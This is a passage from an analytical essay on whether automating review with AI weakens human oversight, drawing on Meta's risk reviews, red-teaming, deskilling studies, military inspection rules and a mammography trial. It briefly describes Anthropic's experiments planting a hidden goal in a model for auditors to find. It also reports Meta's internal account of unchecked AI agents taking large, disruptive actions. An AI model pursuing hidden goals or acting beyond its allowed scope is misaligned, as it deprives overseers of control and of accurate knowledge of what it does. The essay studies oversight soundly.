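People still make the release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, and it can also recommend approving the release or ask for further evaluation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. So someone has the authority to stop a release, which was not true of every pipeline in the earlier sections. But that person can act only on what the testers found, and the leaders who hear a request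 for more testing also bear the cost of a delay.

### People and machines as investigators

Microsoft's red team combines people and software in a similar way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) recommends automation for covering more risks, and the team has released software for this purpose. The paper also distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which measures only harms that somebody has already defined.

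Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people crucial. One reason they give is specialised knowledge, such as knowledge of medicine, but this reason has become weaker as models have learned more. Their point about culture and emotion remains stronger. People's reactions determine whether an answer would humiliate someone in a particular community or frighten a person in distress, and a model's predictions of those reactions need to be checked against real people.

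Anthropic has tested human and automated investigators on the same problem. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three of the teams found it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave an AI agent the same problem. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of its investigations, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent.

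The people did better, but four teams are a tiny sample, and they worked under different conditions from the agent. Models have also improved so much since 2025 that the agent's score is a poor guide to how current ones would do. The result about cost is more lasting. A company can run an agent a hundred times over a weekend, so even an agent that usually fails may be worth having if someone can tell its real discoveries from its false alarms.

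The method also avoids the problem of counting failures. Because Anthropic had planted the hidden goal, it knew what there was to find and could calculate how often investigators found it, which isn't possible in an ordinary red-teaming exercise. But somebody had to think of the planted flaw, so a good score doesn't prove that the same investigators would find a flaw nobody has imagined.

Investigators can also examine a model's internal activity, which might reveal problems that don't show in its answers. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can supplement the other tests, but a company that used them to justify less human red-teaming would be going beyond what the tools' developers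 claim.

Someone also has to decide where to look next. That decision resembles choosing between safety research proposals, where even the best model in the *TASTE* study barely beat guessing. For now, the strongest case for automation in red-teaming is that it frees people to make this decision and examine strange results, while machines repeat known tests and try huge numbers of variations. A company could use the freed time this way or cut staff instead, and Meta's product reviews are one example of how that choice can turn out.

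### Meta's product-risk reviews

Meta's reviewers assess new products and features, but they face the same difficulty of predicting harm that has not happened yet. For years, Meta's risk teams asked whether each new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People were still doing almost all of this work when Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

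Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. It usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches the product. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

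A Meta policy lead said in June 2025 that the tool flags requirements and does not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine. If nobody else reviews the project, the distinction hardly matters, because a risk the tool misses produces no requirement and the product goes out as if the tool had approved it.

The process also relies on product teams, who have the least reason to delay a launch. Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks. The team bears the full burden of a delay but only a small part of the harm from an error that escapes review.

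Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She told NPR that a company needs more AI to combine speed with quality, though people need to check the system. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that experts often used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Protti says the company now catches problems while engineers are still writing the code, when the problems are easier to fix.

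In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a New York Times report that most of the affected staff reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. It also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing product development. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that, thanks to better technology, "we don't need as many roles". A Meta spokesperson told People Matters that the changes reflected the programme's maturity.

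### What the regulator's order required

Meta had to keep these reviews. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, had accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy agreement, and the company paid a $5 billion penalty. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must assess the risks, the safeguards and whether users receive enough notice, and record its decision.

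Products with a material risk need a fuller written statement, which also lists any known safeguards Meta rejected and why. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products for minors and products that use health or biometric data.

The order's section on these reviews does not require a person to carry them out. The order mentions "manual reviews" elsewhere, as one way for Meta to check that outside app developers follow its rules. It also requires Meta to adjust its privacy programme as more efficient technology becomes available. Automating the reviews therefore doesn't seem to break the order by itself, although the drafters in 2020 probably assumed that people would do most of the reviewing.

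The order relies more on checking the programme as a whole. Every two years, an independent assessor must judge whether it works and explain the sampling and testing behind that judgment, without relying mainly on what Meta's managers say. The assessor could measure the error rate that matters here by having experts redo a random sample of the automated decisions.

### Who decides that a case is novel

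Meta's main defence is that it automates only low-risk decisions and keeps human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It told Fortune much the same, and neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report. It makes sense to use people where known tests are weakest. But Allyn and Bond saw internal documents showing that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The FTC's order treats every product directed at minors as a material risk, so many of those reviews are hard to see as routine.

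The harder problem is recognising that a case is novel before anybody has examined it. A questionnaire can cover every risk Meta has seen before, but a product team that has not thought of a new risk will answer honestly and still receive an instant decision.

The plan depends on how well the system picks out risky projects and how well reviewers use the time they save, as a hypothetical example shows. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, so suppose there are 30,000, of which 300 involve a serious and unfamiliar risk. If people review everything in a hurry and catch 60 percent of these risks, 120 get through. Now suppose Meta automates 90 percent of the reviews, and the system correctly sends 240 of the 300 risky projects to people. The other 60 get through. If the reviewers use the time they save to catch 75 percent of the risks they see, they miss another 60. The total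 is again 120, so automation saves a great deal of work without letting more of these risks through.

If Meta cuts reviewers instead, and those who remain still catch only 60 percent, the total rises to 156. The plan's safety depends on how much of the saved time Meta leaves with the experts, so the job cuts are more worrying than the automation.

Meta also says it audits the automated decisions, but a random audit would do little about these risks. If auditors checked 1,000 of the 27,000 automated reviews, they would expect to find about two of the 60, and by then the products might already be in use. The audit would still show whether the system handles ordinary cases well, and finding even two might be enough to make Meta look more closely at how it selects cases.

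Critics doubt that AI should assess such risks at all. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that the work requires expertise in several fields and an understanding of context that AI lacks. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. EPIC also cites Meta, whose rules had allowed its chatbots to have sexual conversations with users known to be minors. The company changed the rules only after journalists reported on them. An AI reviewer applying those rules would have approved the chatbots. But people wrote the rules, so keeping human reviewers doesn't guarantee that such failures will be caught either. A reviewer helps in such a case only if they can say that the policy is wrong and someone has to consider the objection.

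By March 2026, Protti described a process in which AI does the first pass in most cases and experts double-check its work, with manual processes as "the fallback — not the default". This is far more cautious than the instant decisions described in 2025 if experts check every case, but it may be the same system if they check only a sample. Protti calls the results clear and says protections have improved, but gives no error rates, though Meta's audits should have produced some.

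Other evidence about the results is indirect. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that Meta had considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent and replacing much of their work with AI agents. It laid off 10 percent of its employees in May 2026 but dropped its plans for a second round in November, after staff revolted and internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as expected. Meta had misjudged how soon AI could take over work whose output was fairly easy to measure, and it could make the same mistake about risk review and take much longer to notice.

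InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40 percent. Changes to the company's code rose by 220 percent over a year, and new or updated features that reached users rose by 36 percent. If all three figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per feature stayed about the same. The figures cover the whole company, and many of the incidents may have been unrelated to risk review. But they suggest that the remaining risk staff had about a third more features to cover, with over a hundred fewer colleagues.

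## Does cheap checking hollow out oversight?

Meta still reviews new products for risk, although it has cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. A formal process can stay in place like this even if the organisation loses its real ability to detect and correct errors, which is what hollowing out means. The argument that cheap checking by models will hollow out oversight has four premises:

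1. Checking by models keeps getting cheaper relative to checking by people.
2. An organisation bears only part of the loss from its escaped errors.
3. An organisation that removes its reviewers also removes its means of seeing that loss.
4. Review capacity takes a long time to rebuild.

The conclusion is that organisations will tend to remove human review before the replacement is adequate. The first two premises explain why they would do this, and the other two explain why the mistake would last. A company that saw its losses immediately and could bring its reviewers back within a week would soon correct the mistake.

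### When the model is the better checker

The first premise is hard to dispute because a model can now judge a post for about a cent. But if models already check better than people, companies that switch to them are not switching too early.

Medicine has some of the best evidence for this objection. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. In another trial, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so leaving the final decision to a doctor made the result worse.

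The objection holds for many well-defined checks, such as ordinary reported posts, routine code changes and labels with a clear answer. No comparable result exists for choosing between safety research proposals or finding unknown failures in a new model. The objection also depends on evidence that the checking is adequate, which the Swedish researchers provided by counting the cancers that appeared between screenings.

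### Whether bad publicity is enough

Errors can cost companies money through bad publicity and lost customers, which weakens the second premise. How much it weakens the premise depends on how often an error becomes a scandal. In the earlier worked example, an escaped error costs the firm $20 and society $100. If one escaped error in a million caused a scandal costing the firm $10 million, the firm's average loss per escaped error would rise to $30. Its break-even error rate would fall from 4.2 to 2.8 percent, still far above society's 0.83 percent. The two rates would match if eight in a million escaped errors caused such scandals.

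How much publicity a failure gets also depends on whom it harms. In June 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The same failure would have attracted much less attention if it had affected only a few small shops.

The objection is strongest for code review, because a software company has to repair its own outages. At Meta, the time staff spent on major technical and security incidents rose by 70 percent in a year. The objection is weaker for moderation, where most victims are users with little influence. It fails in the worst cases of releasing a dangerous model, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

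### Errors that surface on their own

Some failures come to light without a reviewer. Programs crash, banned users complain, and a cancer that radiologists missed may cause symptoms before the next screening. But bad training labels and missed threats seldom surface this way.

Having people present isn't enough to reveal a gradual failure either. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians can recognise an individual prediction that makes no sense, but routine use had not revealed that the model had become unreliable across patients, which someone could find only by collecting the outcomes and calculating the error rate.

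A company that dismisses most of its reviewers can still pay a few people to do random audits. This weakens the third premise for ordinary errors, because the company can no longer track them only if it cuts measurement too, as Facebook in effect had to do in 2020. The premise is harder to reject for rare, severe errors, which random audits seldom catch.

### Why a promise to rehire may come too late

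If automated review works poorly, a company can hire people again. YouTube began bringing reviewers back about six months after it sent them home in 2020, but these were people who already knew the work.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much checking skill a company needs if it plans to retrain people only when its automated checker fails. Suppose its staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and retraining takes four periods to have any effect. To still have the 100 units of skill it needs in the last period before retraining helps, the company must start with about 137, since 137 × 0.9³ is roughly 100.

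Gan and Gan also show why a better checker can leave a company less able to catch errors when the checker fails. While the checker works, a skilled person adds less to a good one than to a poor one, so a company with a good checker spends less on keeping people in practice. In their numerical illustration, the company with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 percent when it first fails. For the company with the worst checker, detection falls from 86.8 percent to 75.0 percent.

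Both companies in the illustration foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of their errors, so the result doesn't depend on the second premise. The thin reserve of skill may even be reasonable, because the better checker lowers total expected costs. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure would raise the first company's costs by about 15 percent.

The gap between the two companies shrinks to six points within ten periods because they start rebuilding as soon as the checker fails. That is fairly reassuring if a period is a week, but not if it is a year. The recovery also depends on the company noticing the failure, since nobody has a reason to retrain if the checker silently starts approving bad work. In the model, people and the checker are partial substitutes, but some tools make an expert's skill more valuable.

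### Fewer juniors become experts

Rebuilding is slower still if nobody has been learning the work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. Juniors become experts partly by doing routine tasks, which are also the first that companies automate. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the stock of human experience changes each year by

δ × study^γ × (practice + σ × simulation)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

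Here γ is the weight of study relative to practice, σ measures how realistic simulated practice is, d is the share of experience lost each year, and δ sets the overall rate of learning. Because the formula multiplies study by practice, extra lectures are a poor substitute for doing the work.

Suppose γ is 0.3, d is 10 percent, and a profession has been gaining experience as fast as it loses it. Companies then automate 90 percent of the practical work. New experience accumulates at only a fifth of the old rate, but the profession still has about two-thirds of its expertise after five years and half after ten. The decline is slow enough that several successive managers could miss it. If simulation half as realistic as the real work replaced all the lost practice, new experience would accumulate at two-thirds of the old rate.

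These parameters are invented, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make simulation much better and cheaper. Getting employers to pay for the practice may be harder, since a trained junior can leave for a competitor. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites two studies that found that junior hiring declined at firms adopting AI. These declines fit the first step of the argument but don't show that there will be too few experts later.

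The loop matters most in code review, where reviewers usually learned by writing code. It matters less for front-line moderators, who can learn a written policy much faster than a programmer can learn to judge a complex system.

### Experts' judgment becomes training data

Today's experts face what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects a model or decides an unusual case, the company can record the decision and train the next model on it. The expert's work gradually turns the unusual cases that justified their pay into routine ones. An expert who refused to do this work would gain little, because a competitor could sell similar knowledge.

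This threatens the expert's income, but it does not by itself harm oversight. If the model learns to handle the case, the company can check such cases just as well for less money. Oversight is at risk when the record contains the verdict without the reasons. A moderator may remove a post because a harmless-looking phrase has become a threat in one town. A model trained on that decision might remove posts with the phrase everywhere, and the moderator who could have explained the mistake may have left.

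Experts who act together also have more power than the theory suggests. In 2026 Meta began recording the keystrokes and mouse movements of its US employees to teach AI agents to use computers. Employees feared they were training their replacements, and Meta paused the programme in June after widespread protests. But Meta had also moved engineers into a unit that wrote programming problems for training data, and TechSpot reports that this data helped train a model released in July.

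### Human labels go out of date

A model that replaces human reviewers after training on their decisions still needs new decisions from them to keep up with changes in what it reviews. Suppose a moderation model errs on 3 percent of familiar kinds of post and 40 percent of new kinds. If the share of new kinds rises from zero by 4 percentage points a year, it reaches 12 percent after three years, and the overall error rate is 7.4 percent. A test on the old human labels would still show 3 percent, because those labels cover only the familiar kinds.

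Modern language models reduce part of this problem. When a rule changes, the company can rewrite the policy in the prompt without collecting thousands of new decisions. Changes in users' behaviour are harder to handle, because someone must notice a new insult or type of fraud before anyone can write a rule about it. The company could let the model label new posts, but Catalini and colleagues compare training on such output to photocopying a photocopy. If the model labels a new insult as a joke, the next model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

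The company needs far fewer human labels to keep a model current than it needed to build the first one. It stops getting new labels only if it cuts even this small amount of labeling.

### How much skill professionals lose

The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from Poland, where hospitals introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later unassisted ones.

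The study was observational and included only 19 doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

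A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
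| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, though the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23 percent. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would support the view that companies can rebuild review, at least with people who never stopped doing the job.

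Evidence about learners is also mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later performed better, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks using a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a test without AI afterwards, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

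How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Participants who let it write the code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86 percent, while the three least engaged patterns of use averaged between 24 and 39 percent. But participants chose their own approach, and the six patterns included only 26 people in total. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it measures early learning rather than effects over a career.

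In a review of similar experiments, Fan concludes that AI can reduce learning but finds no basis for saying that it does so across whole populations. In one experiment with about a thousand school students, a chatbot that gave answers improved practice results by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints improved practice results even more and caused no detectable loss. In another experiment, people who had used an assistant did better on a later test taken without it.

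Outside medicine and software, aviation is the best comparison. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. Skills decay without use, but people who once had them may recover them quickly. An American reactor operator who misses the required number of shifts in a quarter can return to duty after 40 supervised hours. Training a new operator takes far longer, so losing junior staff is more serious than letting experts' skills decay.

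### Where the objections hold

The four objections apply very differently to the kinds of review:

| | Are models already better? | Do errors cost the firm? | Do errors surface on their own? | Can the firm rebuild quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Often, for ordinary posts | Little, unless they make news | Some wrong removals do; missed violations rarely do | Yes for front-line staff; no for language and policy experts |
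| Code review | For many routine changes | Largely | Crashes do; security flaws may not | Only if people still understand the code |
| Labeling | Often, where answers are clear | Yes, through worse models | Seldom | Yes for general labelers; less so for specialists |
| Red-teaming and release review | For known tests | Only up to what the firm can lose | Often only after release | Probably not |

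The argument is therefore weak for routine code changes, where a company that cuts too much human review will probably suffer the consequences and notice its mistake. It is strong for missed violations in less common languages and for the open-ended search for dangers in new models. A company can be right to automate most of its review and still weaken the small part that protects against the worst errors.

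### What Meta reversed in Project OT

Meta's Project OT (Organization Transformation) is a partial test of whether a company can undo cuts made in the expectation of better AI. The plan, mentioned earlier, was to have AI agents do much of the staff's work, and it covered staff generally, not reviewers in particular. Executives drew it up at a retreat in January 2026, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Meta told Reuters that the 60 percent figure for cuts described scenarios for certain teams and that it never intended to cut the whole company by that much.

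On the night of 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg halted planning for the second wave of job cuts, due in November. The first wave went ahead the next day and eliminated about 8,000 jobs. Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind. By then employees were in open revolt, and infrastructure teams had been warning of reliability problems since March. An internal post in April described unchecked agents taking large, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. The figures showing far more code but only modestly more features come from a June post, too late to have prompted the decision.

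Meta cancelled the second wave, paused the keystroke recording, and let some engineers return to their old teams from the unit that produced training data, but it kept much of the new structure. By June, at least 11 units had adopted small teams called pods, and transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30 percent. Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not improved as fast as expected, but he still predicted benefits within three to six months. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* points out that the promise of no further "company-wide" layoffs "this year" does not rule out smaller cuts in 2026 or broader ones in 2027.

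Meta could make all of these reversals without hiring anyone. It dropped layoffs that hadn't happened, stopped collecting data and moved people who still worked there. Project OT therefore shows that a company can stop when it sees trouble, but it provides little evidence about whether a company can rebuild a team it has dismissed. Meta also had engineers who could warn it and outages it could count. A platform that has dismissed its only moderators for a language has lost the people most likely to warn it, and the threats it misses don't cause outages.

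## Safeguards an organisation can build

Before a company cuts human review, it can decide what evidence would justify the cut and what would make it bring the reviewers back. Military buyers had written rules for relaxing and restoring inspection long before language models existed, and the Swedish mammography trial shows how to test a model before relying on it.

### Inspection that tightens by rule

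In 1963 the US Department of Defense published MIL-STD-105D, a standard for checking deliveries by sample. The buyer chooses an acceptable percentage of defective items. For each delivery, or lot, the standard then gives a sample size and the number of defective items the sample may contain. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, set out how inspection changes with the supplier's record:

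1. Under normal inspection, the buyer accepts a lot if its sample contains no more than the permitted number of defective items.
2. After ten accepted lots in a row, the buyer may switch to reduced inspection, with a much smaller sample. The ten samples together must contain few enough defective items, production must be continuous, and the responsible authority must agree.
3. Under reduced inspection, one poor sample brings back normal inspection for the next lot, sometimes even when the lot itself passes.
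4. If the buyer rejects two of the last five lots under normal inspection, tightened inspection begins. The sample usually stays the same size but may contain fewer defective items. Five accepted lots in a row bring back normal inspection.
5. If tightened inspection is still in force after ten lots, sampling stops. The supplier may have to halt production and fix the process, and the buyer often checks every item for a while.

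Relaxing inspection is harder than restoring it. Relaxing it requires ten good lots and someone's approval, while one poor sample ends reduced inspection without anyone's approval.

Brown and Rutemiller calculated what happens over many lots. In one plan, the acceptable level is 2.5 percent:

| Items that are defective | Average sample per lot | Lots rejected | Average number of lots before sampling stops |
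|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | 14 | almost none | over a billion |
| 2.5% | 26 | 4% | 656 |
| 5% | 32 | 33% | 25 |
| 10% | 32 | 78% | 13 |

A very good supplier therefore gets less than half as much inspection as a bad one. But the rules are slow to stop a supplier that is only moderately bad.

In a worked example, 4 percent of items are defective, and each defective item costs $30 to replace later. Checking nothing therefore costs $1.20 per item, while checking every item costs $1.60. Sampling costs $1.36, including the cost of replacing defective items. By Deming's all-or-none rule, the buyer should not inspect at all, but the extra 16 cents for sampling pays for finding out if quality gets worse. If 10 percent of items became defective and nobody noticed, checking nothing would cost $3 per item.

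A platform that audits its own model has a reason to want the model to pass, because it loses the savings from automating review if the model fails. A military buyer, by contrast, inspects another party's goods and can send them back.

### A staged reduction for one category

Suppose a platform receives 200,000 reports of harassment a month in one language and pays 50 cents to have a person judge each one. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

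Before anyone tests the model, the platform writes down two limits. At most 3 percent of ordinary decisions may be wrong, which is about the error rate of its reviewers, and at most 5 percent of credible threats of violence may bypass human review. The platform sets these limits first because a manager who already knows that the model errs on 3.4 percent of posts can easily find reasons to set the limit at 3.5.

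For the next month, people go on deciding every post while the model judges the same posts without affecting anything. The platform draws 2,000 posts at random, and two careful readers who see neither verdict decide what the right answer was. At $2 per post, this costs $4,000. The model passes if it got no more than 47 wrong. A model with a true error rate of 3 percent would do that well only about one time in 20, while one with a rate of 2 percent would pass nearly nine times in ten. (Dividing three by the limit would give a sample of only 100, but this test has to allow for some errors.)

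The comparison between the model and human reviewers is more precise when both judge the same posts. Suppose the reviewers got 60 posts wrong and the model 40, including ten that both got wrong. That leaves 50 posts that only the reviewers got wrong and 30 that only the model got wrong. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about one test in 30. Somebody should read the 30 posts that only the model got wrong, because they may have something in common, such as sarcasm, that people should keep judging.

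If one report in 1,000 contains a credible threat, the random sample will contain only about two. The platform therefore takes 200 confirmed threats from old cases and runs them through its planned routing, which sends a post to a human reviewer if the user who reported it marked it as a threat or the model gives it even a small chance of being one. If no more than four of the 200 skip human review, the platform can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar threats would. The procedure that Chatrath and colleagues propose may yield no review rule that meets the limits, in which case people should keep reviewing the category.

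If the model passes, the platform changes only this category. If it changed several at once, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a rise in complaints, and it would have fewer experienced reviewers to call back from related work. People still review the 20,000 posts a month that the routing sends them, and the model decides the other 180,000. The monthly cost falls from $100,000 to $16,000, which covers $10,000 for reviewers, $2,000 for the model and $4,000 for careful audits of 500 of the model's decisions every week.

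The platform can adapt the military rules to decide when to restore human review. A week fails if more than 15 of its 500 audited decisions are wrong. The whole category automatically returns to human reviewers after two failed weeks out of five, or after a single week with more than 25 errors. The model can resume the work only after passing the parallel test again.

If the error rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, this trigger would restore review within three weeks more than 90 percent of the time. By then the model would have made about 2,500 extra errors. If the rate stayed at 2 percent, the trigger would restore review needlessly once every two to three years, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

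If ten threats a month bypassed human reviewers, the weekly audits would find one only about every nine months. The platform therefore repeats the test on old threats whenever it changes the model or the routing, and adds to it any new threats that users or the police report.

An automatic trigger for restoring human review won't work if the reviewers have left. Keeping the displaced reviewers for the first three months would use up about $250,000 of the savings from automation, though they could work on other queues. After that, the platform needs a contract that supplies trained reviewers at short notice, or restoring review will take as long as hiring.

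The procedure also enforces whatever limits the company chooses, including bad ones. In the earlier worked example, a limit of 3 percent would be below the firm's break-even error rate but far above society's.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if AI sorted the images first. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned each woman to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, any suspicious areas the AI had marked. They always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back.

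*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the researchers set their trial's limits in advance. They planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Standard reading was finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could halt the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3. They also watched the share of women called back, because a fall below the earlier average of 2.1 percent could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

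The main test took longer because it counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than standard reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
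| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The higher detection rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

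ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported reading also reduced interval cancers by 12 percent. But there were 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial did show that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse. Its rate of interval cancers is probably between 0.65 and 1.18 times the standard rate, just inside the limit of 1.2. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

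A platform can copy the limits set in advance and the early stopping point, but it should be careful about copying the conclusion. The trial supports going from two readers to one, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas the platform in the example goes from one reviewer to none for 90 percent of its posts. The trial did not test the obvious next saving, which is to drop the readings of examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At the safety check, radiologists had found only six cancers in those 30,464 examinations.

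The researchers could also count the cancers that both methods missed, because most missed cancers are eventually diagnosed, while many missed threats are never discovered. People who harass others also learn which words a model overlooks, a problem cancer screening doesn't have because tumours don't adapt to evade the software.

Models also change much faster than the trial could report, since its final results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. The trial used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the same system. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 percent. The update seems to have been an improvement, but it changed which examinations would get a second reader. A platform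 that replaces its model every few months can't run a five-year trial each time, though it can repeat the parallel month.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun using AI support. Lång, who led the study, says the bar for starting is rather low, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Lång also told ecancer that hospitals need continuous monitoring. A region could easily connect the software and neglect the monitoring, because the radiologists' workload falls with or without it.

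### Planted threats in airport baggage

The staged procedure still depends on the people who judge the remaining cases. Seeded errors can show whether those people are paying attention, and airports have long used them in a practice called threat image projection. While a screener examines the X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb, and the screener then learns whether they caught it.

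The planted images are useful partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners found more weapons when weapons were common, and stayed more alert when weapons became rare again. Airports also use the images to measure performance. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who score below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

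Screeners' scores on planted images are probably too high. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic because the threat looked out of place or was somewhere no attacker would put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88 percent of planted threats on average. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82 percent of the others.

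Putting more of the planted threats inside bags would help, because screeners judged only 8 percent of those images unrealistic, compared with 65 percent of images with threats planted on loose items in trays. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise keeping some threats on loose items so that screeners continue to check those items. Scores for detecting planted threats are still useful for comparing screeners, since screeners who catch more of them also do better in a certification test.

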